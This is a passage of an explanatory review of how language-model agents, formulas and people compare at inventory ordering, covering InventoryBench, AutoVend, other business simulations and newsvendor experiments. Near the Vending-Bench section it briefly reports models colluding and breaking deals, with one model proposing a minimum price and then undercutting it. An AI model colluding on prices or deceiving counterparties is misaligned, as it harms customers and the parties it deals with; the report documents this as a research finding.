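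Li and Hai's own tests rely on relationships that must hold in any correct formulation. More storage space, for instance, can never raise the minimum cost. The tests raised no false alarms and caught 56.1% of the main kinds of error that the researchers had planted. That rate assumes a trusted list of the required limits. Without such a list, as in ordinary use, the tests caught none of the missing limits. They also missed about 61% of tenfold errors in a single number, because a formulation with such an error still responds in the right direction when the number changes. They caught the rest almost entirely by swapping the numbers for two interchangeable products, which is impossible for a shop that has no such pair.

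A second language model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, caught more. Voting over five attempts, it found 93.2% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 11.7% of correct formulations. Lian and colleagues object that a reviewing model shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. Li and Hai's result doesn't settle this, because they planted the errors themselves, so the reviewer was not checking its own misreading. A reviewer, human or machine, also cannot find information that the manager never mentioned, such as a product's shelf life.

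An owner who wants to audit the system also needs to check the code, because it may not match the written formulation. *ORSMT* (2026) compared language models' written formulations with the code they then produced. In 951 pairs that could be compared completely, the code added a limit in 546 cases and dropped one in 415, and some did both.

### When the assumptions stop being true

A formulation can become outdated. If a supplier's lead time rises from five days to nine, the solver keeps using five until somebody changes the number. An agent that reads the supplier's email might respond the same morning, and supporters of letting the model decide see this as its main advantage over a formula.

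The language model can read the email in either system. In the one with a solver, it would then change the lead time in the table and run the solver again. The owner would see "lead time: 5 to 9 days", which is much easier to check against the email than a jump in the order from 30 units to 52. Duan and colleagues also recommend human approval for high-impact actions and "fallback policies when assumptions drift".

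This is a sensible design, but their experiments don't test it, because the interview ends before the first order and the true figures never change afterwards. The design also works only for news that fits a row of the table. A street festival, for example, raises demand for one Saturday, but the table has a single demand distribution for the whole period. A solver also doesn't protect the shop from a model that overreacts. If the model records a two-day delay as six days, the solver will work out the best order for a six-day delay.

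## The case for combining formula, model and human judgement

A solver cannot account for a street festival that is missing from its data, while a language-model agent that sets the whole order may read about the festival and buy far too much. Baek and colleagues propose avoiding both problems by dividing the decision between a formula, a language model and a person. They support this proposal with two experiments, one on InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 simulated ordering problems that involve no people, and the other a classroom game in which 69 people placed orders with different kinds of help.

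### Four ways to divide the work

Each problem in InventoryBench follows one product for about a year. The shop starts with no stock and five weeks of past demand figures, orders once a week, and loses any sale it cannot fill. In 720 of the problems, demand follows one of ten artificial patterns, such as a steady level, a sudden jump or a slow decline. The other 600 use the 2019 sales of 200 H&M products, and in these the model also gets the date and a description of the product.

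In the three lead-time settings, orders arrive immediately, after exactly four weeks, or unpredictably. In the unpredictable setting, an order is equally likely to take one, two or three weeks or never arrive. The profit on a sale is 1, 4 or 19 times the cost of holding an unsold unit for a week, so the critical fractile is 0.50, 0.80 or 0.95.

The formula is a capped base-stock policy. With a lead time of L weeks, its target is

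(1 + L) × average demand + z × √(1 + L) × standard deviation of demand

where z depends on the critical fractile (0 at a fractile of 0.50, 0.84 at 0.80 and 1.64 at 0.95). No single order may exceed average demand plus 1.64 standard deviations. Suppose demand averages 100 a week with a standard deviation of 25, the lead time is four weeks and the fractile is 0.80. The target is then 547. A shop with 350 units on hand and on order is 197 short, but the cap limits its order to 141.

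The formula gives every past week the same weight, so it adapts slowly. If demand doubles from 100 to 200 after 20 weeks of data, the formula's average is still only 120 five weeks later.

Baek and colleagues tested the formula alone, the model alone and two combinations. In one combination, the model estimates the lead time and the average and spread of demand, and the formula turns these estimates into an order. In the other, the formula suggests an order and the model chooses the final quantity, with instructions that explain how the formula works and when to override it. The model can also write short notes to use the following week.

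The score is the shop's profit divided by what it would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over, and a loss counts as zero. These are the averages over all 1,320 problems:

| Arrangement | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.459 | 0.460 |
| Model forecasts, formula orders | 0.501 | 0.493 | 0.458 |
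| Formula suggests, model orders | 0.538 | 0.514 | 0.461 |

With Gemini and Grok, both combinations did better than either method alone. With GPT-5 Mini, the combinations made almost no difference, and Baek and colleagues suspect that the model mostly ignored the formula's suggestions.

### Why the best division changes

The overall averages hide large differences between situations. The next table gives Gemini's scores, and its first four rows cover only problems in which every order arrives on time.

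| Situation | Formula alone | Model alone | Model forecasts, formula orders | Formula suggests, model orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable demand | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.780 | 0.771 |
| Steadily rising demand | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.791 | 0.761 |
| Sudden fall in demand | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.656 | 0.611 |
| Real H&M products | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| Orders that can vanish | 0.154 | 0.353 | 0.218 | 0.385 |

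When demand is stable, the formula's assumptions are correct and a model can only add mistakes. In one such problem, demand averaged 100 and happened to reach 145 in week 9. Gemini wrote in its notes that demand had risen to a new level, and it forecast 145 to 150 for the next week. Demand over the next five weeks was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. By week 14, Gemini's notes described a downward trend, although the underlying average had not changed at any point.

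The same tendency to find patterns helps when demand has actually changed. In a problem where average demand doubled in week 16, Gemini treated the first high figure as a possible outlier and the second as evidence of a change, then raised its forecast to about 220. It still did better when it passed its forecast to the formula than when it chose the order itself, because the formula handles lead times and safety stock more precisely.

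Models did not detect every kind of change. The formula alone was also best, sometimes only slightly, when demand changed level twice, changed only in variability, depended on the previous week's demand, or rose and fell in a regular wave. Those waves lasted 5, 10 or 25 weeks and had no cause that a model could identify. With real products, a model could use the calendar, as Gemini did when it predicted that swimwear would sell in spring and not in November.

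The ranking reverses when orders vanish, because the formula keeps counting them as stock on the way. For an H&M strap top in week 10, the formula counted 936 units and recommended ordering nothing. Gemini detected that three shipments had never arrived, estimated the true figure at 390 and ordered 210. A model that only supplies forecasts to the formula cannot easily make this correction, because the formula still subtracts the missing goods from the order.

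The formula's suggestion could also make the model perform worse. When orders could vanish and a lost sale cost 19 times as much as holding a unit, Gemini scored higher without the suggestion on nine of the ten artificial patterns and on the real products.

The overall winner depends on the one-third of problems in which orders vanish. Without them, the arrangement in which Gemini makes the forecasts for the formula would come first, by 0.631 to 0.615. Few firms lose a quarter of their orders without being told, so a firm with reliable suppliers should probably prefer that arrangement, even though it came second overall.

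### Response to the cost of a lost sale

To see whether each method held more stock when a lost sale cost more, Baek and colleagues measured the share of weeks that ended with stock left over, which they call the implicit critical fractile. With Gemini, the shares were:

| Arrangement | Fractile 0.50 | Fractile 0.80 | Fractile 0.95 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.470 | 0.527 | 0.597 | 0.127 |
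| Model forecasts, formula orders | 0.586 | 0.643 | 0.691 | 0.105 |
| Formula suggests, model orders | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.741 | 0.069 |
| Model alone | 0.736 | 0.752 | 0.764 | 0.028 |

The more control Gemini had, the less the orders responded to costs. By itself, it had stock left over in about three-quarters of weeks, whatever a lost sale cost. Lead times would keep even a good policy from matching the fractile exactly, so Baek and colleagues compare only how much the share of weeks with leftover stock rose with the cost of a lost sale. The ranking was nearly the same for Grok and GPT-5 Mini. The formula alone responded most, followed by the formula using the model's forecasts, but Grok responded slightly more by itself than when it was given a suggestion.

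Holding extra stock does little harm when lost sales are expensive. With stable demand, a four-week lead time and a fractile of 0.95, Gemini alone scored 0.842 and the formula 0.876. At a fractile of 0.50, Gemini's score fell to 0.015 and the formula's to 0.519. Sellers of cheap, low-margin goods therefore have more reason than sellers of high-margin goods to let the formula make the final calculation.

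### Adding a person

In the classroom experiment, each participant could play three games, each with a different product and a different kind of help. The swimwear arrived as soon as they ordered it and the blazers took a week. The trousers also took a week, but a quarter of orders never came. The researchers assigned the kinds of help at random:

- The person saw the formula's suggestion and chose the order.
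- The person also saw the model's suggestion, with a short explanation, and chose the order.
- The model placed the orders, and every four weeks the person could write it advice.

People who saw the model's advice and made the final decision did best, with an average score of 0.534. That is 10% higher than 0.484, the better of the scores for a person with only the formula and a model with only the formula. When the model placed the orders with occasional guidance, scores were 0.07 lower, about the level people reached without a model. Baek and colleagues point out that a stronger model, or a better way of guiding it, could narrow or reverse that gap.

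The changes people made to the model's orders suggest why their input helped. In the trousers game they ordered more than the model in the later weeks, because the model sometimes followed the formula in counting goods that would never arrive. They ordered fewer blazers in summer and more towards autumn, and they often stepped in just after a jump in demand. Models make the same kinds of corrections to formulas. Baek and colleagues therefore call people and models "co-pilots" that reason in similar ways but do not always miss the same things.

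### How many people gained

A higher average does not prove that anyone did better with the model than they or the model would have done alone. If weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it, the pairs would average higher than both people alone and the model alone, even though no pair had beaten its stronger member.

To rule this out directly, the researchers would need each person's score in the same game with and without the model's advice, but nobody played the same game twice, so they used a bound instead. Each person's benchmark is the better of two scores, their own without the model and the model's without them. Suppose 80% of people have a benchmark of 0.5 or less, and 60% score above 0.5 with the model's advice. These groups add up to 140% of the participants, so at least 40% must be in both groups and have beaten their benchmark.

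The same argument works at any cut-off score t:

share who gain ≥ share with a benchmark of t or less − share scoring t or less with advice

Baek and colleagues looked for the cut-off that gave the largest difference in each game. They concluded that at least 60.5% of people gained in the swimwear game, 30.2% in the blazer game and 35.9% in the trousers game.

The two lower figures are weaker evidence than they look. There were only about 21 people for each kind of help in each game, and picking the largest difference between two small groups exaggerates it. Even if the advice had changed nothing, the largest difference could average about 17 percentage points by chance. The researchers' 95% intervals all exclude zero, but that is weak evidence of an effect because this method almost never gives a result of zero.

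The bound also counts any gain, however small, and does not reflect how much other people lost. The average gain over the benchmark was 0.048 for swimwear, −0.012 for blazers and 0.022 for trousers, and only the swimwear figure is clearly different from zero. The evidence that many people gained is therefore good for the swimwear game but much weaker for the other two.

The players were also students in a voluntary classroom game that did not affect their grades. A professional buyer might know more about blazers, or might be too busy to read the model's explanation for each of 3,000 products. The experiment cannot show which of these differences would matter more.

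### A better formula

The formula in these comparisons was deliberately simple. On the project's site, *InventoryBench*, the researchers write that language models are "not a drop-in replacement" for established formulas, and they invite others to submit better methods. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) at JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, did so in *SabreAgent*. Their formulas scored 0.618 without any language model, well above the 0.538 of the best combination.

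Their program runs nine simple forecasting methods side by side and gives more weight to those that have recently predicted well. It also simulates how much stock will be left when today's order arrives. A textbook target doesn't account for lost sales. If 100 customers find the shelf empty and leave, they take no stock, but the textbook calculation subtracts their demand anyway, which tends to make orders too large.

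In an even simpler and more damaging comparison, Liu and colleagues gave each problem one fixed stock target, chosen with hindsight, which scored 0.589. That beat the original formula and all nine arrangements that used a language model. No shop could have known those targets in advance, but a model that can change its order every week ought to be able to beat a fixed target, and none of the models did with a four-week lead time.

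The models' main advantage over the formula was that they could handle vanishing orders. The new program can handle them too, by subtracting the number of units on the way from the number expected. Suppose 300 units are on the way, 100 of them arrive and the shop orders 120 more. Next week's total on the way should be 320, so if it is 200, the new order has vanished.

That comparison may be unfair to the models, though. Baek and colleagues describe a version in which the total of orders in transit still includes lost orders, so a model has to infer the loss from missing deliveries, whereas in the version Liu and colleagues describe, the total excludes them. This difference doesn't matter when every order arrives on time, and in that case the new formulas still scored 0.695, compared with 0.631 for the best combination.

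Liu and colleagues also had advantages that a real shop would lack. They chose the form of one part of their calculation after seeing where it did badly on the test problems. Their formulas also take advantage of the fact that placing an order is free in the benchmark. And a firm needs specialists to build such a program, which was the original reason for considering language models.

They did find a use for a language model before operation begins. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used each H&M product description to predict a curve of how sales would vary over the year. The program ran forecasts that used the curve at full strength, at half strength or not at all, and shifted weight towards whichever fitted actual sales best. It can therefore reduce the influence of a mistaken curve as sales figures come in, but it can't do the same for a mistaken order that has already gone to the supplier. The model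 also proposed changes to the ordering rule, and the final program included one of the 52 candidates. Together, the curves and the rule change raised the score from 0.618 to 0.631.

Liu and colleagues then let the same model adjust the finished program's orders every week, within limits, on 124 of the problems. The adjustments clearly helped only for real products whose orders could vanish, where they raised the score by 0.010. For real products with a four-week lead time, they lowered it by 0.030. The other four differences were small enough to be due to chance.

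This is strong evidence against having a cheap model revise every order when a good formula is available. It is weaker evidence about the best current models, because the tests used only small, fast ones. It also casts doubt on the classroom result. The players and the model there were correcting the original formula, and much of their improvement may have come from fixing flaws that a better formula would not have.

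### Human-AI teams in other work

People who work with AI usually do better than people alone, but often worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that human-AI teams scored, on average, 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the person and the AI. Teams gained when the person was stronger and lost when the AI was; *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts the gain at 0.46 and the loss at 0.54. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the losses were concentrated in decision tasks, including demand forecasting.

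Most of those experiments predate generative AI, but results from newer ones look similar. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Teams of people and AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The results varied greatly between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

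The classroom games partly fit this pattern. In the blazer game, the model was strong, matching or beating 70% of the people who had only the formula, and the average gain over the benchmark was slightly negative. If the pattern holds, giving a person the final say will become less valuable as models improve, and may eventually make orders worse.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats the net benefit of AI advice as the value of the information that is new to the person, minus the harm from using the advice badly. When the person and the AI know mostly the same things, the harm exceeds that value. The best arrangement then switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone, with no stage at which the team is best. Combining a model with a buyer's judgement is therefore more useful when the buyer has just spoken to the supplier than when both have picked up only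 the same falling demand and missing deliveries.

Some teams do beat their best member. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with the help of two AI systems and got 81.7% right, compared with about three-quarters for the best AI on each team. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI answers, so people contributed mainly by choosing between them. Players in the classroom game also had two suggestions to compare, one from the formula and one from the model, which may have helped them more than a single suggestion would have.

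Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Their analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement, but experiments in real firms give some reason to think it matters which part the person handles.

### Who makes the final decision

Retailers have tested human overrides on real products, using conventional software instead of language models. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) describes a car parts retailer that let its merchants overrule a data-driven tool's decisions. The merchants' changes cut profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, where the tool had less history to learn from, but lowered profits on mature and declining products.

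In a later experiment at a spare parts chain, merchants could change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, and the algorithm then made the decision. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that this raised profitability by 4.92% over full automation. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to their web appendix. The earlier loss and this gain come from separate experiments, so the difference may have other causes. But it matches the InventoryBench results for reliable deliveries, where a model helped more by correcting the forecast than by correcting the order.

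Alibaba has tried a replenishment system in which the algorithm's decision is final. *AI vs. human buyers* presents evidence that the system ran out of stock less often than human buyers and held less inventory. Its algorithms had learned from the company's own suppliers, unlike a general language model connected to a shop's stock system. Even purpose-built systems seem to need some limits, since Columbia Business School describes later work at Alibaba's Tmall platform in which AI performed best when it did not have complete freedom.

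Whether a person raises or lowers a forecast matters too. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts and found that human adjustments improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while large downward ones typically helped. A firm could therefore ask for a reason, such as a lost delivery, before accepting an increase.

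Baek and colleagues did not test having the buyer correct the forecast and the formula set the order. Given the spare parts experiment, that is the obvious arrangement to try next. A language model would draft the correction from the week's emails, and the buyer would approve it.

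## Do agents beat simple rules over months of operation?

A shop that buys too much stock in January has less money and less space in February. Most of the tests described so far leave this out, because the agent orders a single product and earlier mistakes don't limit what it can afford. An agent that runs a whole business must also choose the products and set the prices, and it may not find out for weeks whether a choice was good.

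Several research groups have built simulations of this kind, lasting up to a year. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful here because it also runs the same business with a textbook ordering rule.

### Twenty vending machines for 180 days

In AutoVend, one agent runs 20 vending machines in places such as factories, campuses, apartment blocks, hotels and offices. It starts with 40,000 yuan, no stock and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Orders take about three days to reach the warehouse. Staff then have to load the products into the machines, which hold up to 200 units each, and every visit costs 35 yuan. The warehouse charges 0.03 yuan per unit per day. Products expire after 30 or 90 days, and the fine for selling an expired product is 1,000 yuan. The final score, called net assets, is cash plus the cost price of all unexpired stock.

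The agent has 18 tools to look up sales, order stock, change prices and send staff to machines. It can also keep 6,000 characters of notes, which remain when the software shortens its record of earlier days.

Shi and colleagues based demand on six months of sales from 99 real machines, about 220,000 units in all. From these records they estimated how popular each product is and how tastes differ between types of site. In the simulation, each product in a machine has an attraction score:

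attraction = popularity at that site × √(share of the machine that is full) × (units on display ÷ 5, at most 1) × (price ÷ normal price)^(−ε) × effect of weather and holidays

The price elasticity ε ranges from 2.4 to 3.5 across sites. With ε = 3, a 10% price rise cuts a product's attraction by about a quarter. When a machine is half empty, the attraction of everything in it falls by 29%, even if the most popular product is still in stock.

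If W is the total attraction of a machine's products, the average number of purchases that customers attempt in a day is

U × W ÷ (U + W)

where U is the most that machine could ever sell on an average day. Better stock therefore brings more sales, but each improvement adds less than the one before. A random shock raises or lowers each day's demand and partly carries over to the next few days. Each customer then picks a product with a probability proportional to its attraction, and the sale is lost if the product has run out. The agent sees what it sold but not what it could have sold.

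To check this model, the researchers re-estimated it without the last eight weeks of records and compared its predictions with what 67 real machines sold in those weeks. Predicted total sales were within 0.7% of actual sales. The model was less accurate for individual machines in individual weeks, where the errors added up to 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeats the average of the previous four weeks. The simulation's profit margins, shelf lives and responses to price and weather are assumptions, so its results are weak evidence of how well an agent would set prices in a real business.

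The competing rule estimates the average and variability of demand from the last 30 days. It sets a target stock level by weighing lost sales against holding and spoilage costs (the critical fractile), and refills the machines to that level once a week (order-up-to replenishment). It picks products by past sales and adjusts prices by trying changes and comparing the profit. It uses only information that the agents can see.

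### One model beat the rule and four did not

The table gives average results over three runs for each model. The model costs are estimates calculated from the asset growth per dollar that Shi and colleagues report.

| Operator | Final net assets, thousand yuan | Standard deviation, thousand yuan | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | $240 |
| Rule | 211 | one run | none |
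| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | $15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | $3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | $19 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | $27 |

All 15 agent runs made money. All three of Sol's runs beat the rule and none of the other 12 did, so a few unlucky runs cannot explain the four low averages. The agents all ran in the same simulated world. The rule also ran with two other sets of random demand, and its results hardly changed, averaging 209 with a standard deviation of 2.

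The standard deviation across runs was about 11% of the mean for Sol, GLM and Sonnet, 20% for DeepSeek and 46% for Kimi. Three runs are too few to measure this precisely, but a business owner could not have relied on Kimi's average.

Shi and colleagues also rank the models by asset growth per dollar of model cost, which puts DeepSeek first and Sol last. A business of this size should ignore that ranking, because Sol cost only $240 (roughly 1,700 yuan) and finished 98,000 yuan ahead of the rule and 175,000 yuan ahead of DeepSeek.

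Sol's advantage probably came from keeping its machines fuller. They were 89% full on average, compared with 65% for the rule. In this simulation, that difference raises the attraction of every product by roughly 17%, and sales by somewhat less. The agents' instructions included the fact that a fuller machine sells faster. The rule calculates its targets from past demand and costs and, as described, doesn't account for the extra customers that a fuller machine attracts.

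Sol did worse than the rule in other respects. It chose slightly less profitable products, and its pricing lost about 30 yuan of potential profit per machine per day, compared with 4 for the rule. Full machines were not enough by themselves, since DeepSeek's were 82% full but held much less profitable products. Sonnet let almost nothing expire, but a machine was completely empty a quarter of the time.

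Sol may therefore have won partly because the rule's targets were too low, which a programmer could fix by raising them. The simulation is also easier than running a real business, because an agent whose cash falls below zero pays no interest and can keep trading.

### What other simulations compare agents with

Four other simulations differ mainly in what they compare agents with. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), agents run a shop that sells to businesses in other countries. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online store that buys each item only after a customer has ordered it. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket, and *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lets each agent run up to four online stores.

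| Simulation | Starting assets | Best agent result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Arena | $80,000 | $188,488 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | $436,195 for a program with the same information |
| MerchantBench | 3,000 yuan | 59,460 yuan (Qwen3.7-Max) | 24,480 yuan for a simple rule, 217,610 for people |
| RetailBench | 30,000 | 24,351 (GPT-5.5) | 131,510 for a rule that sees hidden data |
| E-Commerce Bench | 100,000 yuan | 1,431,425 yuan (GPT-5.6 Sol) | none |

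GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money by 14 in E-Commerce Bench, but the leaderboard lists only language models, so nobody can tell whether a short program would have made 200,000 yuan or five million. The scores do show which models cope best with this market, and that mistakes in it can be ruinous, since 10 of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy.

The same model ran the shop in Business Arena and made an average profit of $89,000. This doubled the shop's money, but the researchers' own program made $356,000, four times as much, without access to hidden data. More than half of all agent runs lost money.

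That program is much more complex than a simple rule. It keeps a running estimate of demand for each product in each country, buys small quantities first, moves money towards whatever sells, and turns stock back into cash near the end. The researchers who wrote it also built the market, so they knew what kind of behaviour it rewards. The result shows that the agents missed most of the available profit, but it is weaker evidence that a firm could write an equally good program for a real market, whose workings nobody knows in advance. A plainer script from another part of the study averaged $144,000 over ten versions of the market. Three of the 15 models did better than that in the one version they faced, but the conditions differed, so the comparison is rough.

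Every day, the rule in MerchantBench removes inactive products and those with supplier problems, and replaces them with products from a market report. It has no model of demand, so it isn't an analytical baseline in the sense used here. Ten of the 16 combinations of model and agent software beat it, three of them narrowly. Beating it isn't a major achievement, because three people who had never run an online shop made about ten times as much profit as the rule. The store also never holds stock, so the test leaves out stock ordering, the decision that formulas handle best.

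In RetailBench, the rule is given the true quality of every supplier and the true effect of every news story, whereas the agents have to infer them from returns, reviews and headlines. Its lead over the agents therefore reflects better information as well as better decisions. But the agents did poorly even without that comparison. RetailBench reports only the best run for each of seven models, and even the best of those finished with less than it started with. Five of the seven ended early, after 58 to 130 days.

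The best-known simulation of this kind is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a single vending machine. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company that has also put agents in charge of real shops, created it. The second version covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI, which tracks the results, a model's score is its average final bank balance across five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, a figure calculated from the simulation's conditions rather than measured by having a person or program run the machine for a year.

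Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. That is less than a fifth of the estimate, but the two figures are not comparable because three models were competing for customers on the same street. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. An agent without competitors might have earned much more.

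### How plans go wrong over months

In 13 of the 15 AutoVend runs, assets grew more slowly in days 136–165 than in days 16–45, although an agent that improves with experience should earn more per day later on. The season may explain part of this, since the first period fell in January and February and the second in May and June. Rising costs also contributed. DeepSeek's gross profit increased, but extra warehouse rent and visits offset most of the gain.

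Some of the mistakes behind those costs are basic. In one run, Kimi placed the same order for 21 products six times in five weeks, although some of them had not sold. It ordered another 80 units of one such product when the warehouse already held 2,158, which cost 65 yuan a day in rent. An order-up-to rule would have ordered none, because it subtracts what the shop already has.

On day 170 of another Kimi run, the agent tried to restock seven sites and the simulator rejected all 49 items. The agent had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units but had not checked whether they were the products it had requested. It then ended the day and waited for a delivery.

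DeepSeek restocked too often. It visited one campus machine on day 125 and again on day 126. The machine earned 5 yuan of gross profit between the visits, and the second visit cost 35 yuan to add four units. GLM repeated mistakes it had already corrected. On day 163 it tried to send four units of a product to each of four sites when only three units were left. It corrected the plan and sent the three units to one site, but five days later it submitted the same impossible plan. Shi and colleagues present these as individual cases and do not say how common they were.

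Agents also neglect routine work, whereas a scheduled program goes through every product every day. In MerchantBench, an agent gets two chances a day to act. On day 104 of one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded that its store could not recover, and it then did nothing on 355 of the remaining 523 occasions. Qwen3.7-Max, which had the best average score, mistakenly treated day 285 as the end of the year in one run and stopped replacing products 83 days before the actual end. In RetailBench, more than 30 products might sell in a day, but none of the selected agents ordered or repriced more than eight a day on average.

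Notes and memory can make results worse when the agent records a wrong conclusion. In one MerchantBench run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones, but demand for each product in that simulation is independent of demand for the others. The agent kept acting on this theory, and the store shrank from 47 products to three.

E-Commerce Bench, where agents bargain with suppliers and often buy the same item again, provides the clearest test of learning. Fan and colleagues measured how much each repeat order cost above the lowest price the agent had already obtained from that supplier. They then shuffled the agent's prices into a random order and measured again. An agent that learns to bargain should do better than the shuffled version, because its prices fall over time, but only two of 18 models did. Agents also returned to suppliers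 who had cheated them. Of the 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a product that the agent bought from the same supplier more than once. The simulation never names the supplier behind a faulty batch, but a tool can trace it.

Some stores in E-Commerce Bench went bankrupt because the agent failed to transfer money it already had. Sales revenue goes into an account on the platform, and the agent has to move it to the bank. A store closes after its bank account has been overdrawn for ten consecutive days. Across all runs, agents had 177 overdrawn days, and on 66 of them the platform account already held enough to cover the shortfall, so an automatic transfer would have cleared the overdraft.

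Agents can also recover from serious mistakes. By day 19 of one Business Arena run, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 of stock. It stopped its own pricing program, sold off the slow products at a loss, reset its prices and suspended advertising, and the business survived. All ten of GPT-5.5's Business Arena runs finished above the starting capital, but in E-Commerce Bench, where sales revenue takes more than a week to arrive, two of GPT-5.5's five runs were bankrupt by day 17.

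The more successful agents write some rules for themselves. In Business Arena, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program that calculates the cost of supplying each country and sets prices with a profit margin of at least 15%. This is close to what supporters of formulas recommend, except that the model chose the formula. The program also keeps applying the margin after the agent has moved on to other tasks, which helps with the problem of attention.

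### One strong model and one simple rule

In AutoVend, four of the five models lost to a textbook rule, but one recent model clearly beat it. That win matters more for judging what agents can do, because a firm can choose which model to deploy. Two of the four that lost are Flash models, which developers build to be fast and cheap. The test also did not include Claude Opus 5.5, which did better than Sonnet in the typhoon study.

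The first reading matters more to a firm about to deploy a model without testing it. Sonnet 5.5, a recent model from a leading developer, made only 37% of the rule's profit even at its highest reasoning effort. A manager who chose it for its general reputation would have earned much more with the rule, which costs nothing to run.

Sol's result shows that a language-model agent can beat a standard formula over months of operation, but not that it can beat the best program a competent analyst could write. On InventoryBench, Liu and colleagues' improved formulas outperformed every combination that had beaten the original formula, and a better program could similarly outperform Sol. The program in Business Arena far outperformed every agent, though those agents used models older than GPT-6.1 Sol and the people who wrote the program had inside knowledge of the market.

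A better test could use the same 20 machines. The researchers would first improve the rule so that its targets account for the customers a full machine attracts. They would tune it on some simulated half-years and test it on others to avoid overfitting. They would then test the strongest current models on the same unseen half-years, with more than three runs each. In a third arrangement, the agent would choose the products and prices while the rule handled orders and visits.

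Some of those half-years should include written news, such as a notice that a factory will close for a week, because AutoVend gives its agents little to read except figures. The researchers should compare profit after model costs, in the worst runs as well as on average. If Sol still finished well ahead of the improved rule and the combination, the case for letting a capable model make the whole decision would be much stronger. If the combination did best, a firm could use the model to choose products and a few lines of code to order them.

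## Do models weigh risk and cost correctly?

GPT-6.1 Sol probably beat the vending-machine rule by keeping its machines fuller, in a simulation where full machines attract customers and unsold stock costs little to store. Stocking this heavily would be expensive with a product that costs nearly as much as it sells for. The right order size depends on the costs of ordering too much and too little, and a model can read every figure correctly and still misjudge those costs.

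The newsvendor problem tests this judgement almost in isolation. In Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment, a product sold for 12 francs, and the order with the highest expected profit was 225 units when each unit cost 3 francs and 75 when each cost 9. In both cases people ordered too close to the average demand of about 150, a bias researchers call the pull to the centre. Ordering exactly 150 loses 11% of the expected profit at the lower cost and practically all of it at the higher cost.

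In both cases the order is wrong by 75 units, which costs a little over 110 francs. That is nearly all the profit the low-profit product can be expected to make. The e-th unit beyond the best order has a chance of selling that is e/300 below break-even, so it loses 12 × e/300 francs on average. Adding up these losses gives about e²/50 francs a round for an error of e units, so an error twice as large costs four times as much.

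### Orders that barely respond to cost

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave this game to GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small model LLaMA-8B. Each run lasted 15 rounds, with demand and profit reported after every round, and the researchers repeated it with ten different demand sequences. In the first experiment the prompt stated the price, the cost and the range of demand but not the formula for the best order. These are the average orders when every demand from 1 to 300 was equally likely:

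| Buyer | Unit cost 3 | Unit cost 9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 150 |
| People (Schweitzer and Cachon) | 177 | 134 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 7 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −11 |

Liu, Chen and Zhong describe this as a stronger form of the human bias, because GPT-4 ordered 100 units too many of the low-profit product, while people ordered only 59 too many. But a buyer who starts from average demand and adjusts too little would order between 75 and 150 units, and all three models ordered more than 150. The two GPT models seem to have ordered roughly 175 units regardless of the product's cost. Gemini 3 Flash also responded weakly to costs in InventoryBench.

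For the high-profit product this hardly mattered, and GPT-4 came slightly closer to the best order than people did. It was costly for the low-profit product, where ordering 175 units every round loses an average of 84 francs a round, while ordering the human average of 134 would earn about 46. The models' written reasons often mention "balance". For example, after a round of high demand, GPT-4o ordered 230 units of the low-profit product, with the stated aim of balancing profit against inventory risk.

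The results looked better when demand was skewed, with a long tail of unusually high values. The best orders were then 165 units for the high-profit product and 135 for the other, and GPT-4o ordered 166 and 139. GPT-4 ordered 168 and 164, so its second order was 29 units too high. Its first order may have been close by luck, since the best order happened to be near what it ordered anyway. When demand was bell-shaped, the best orders were 184 and 117, and GPT-4 again ordered about the same for both products (181 and 176).

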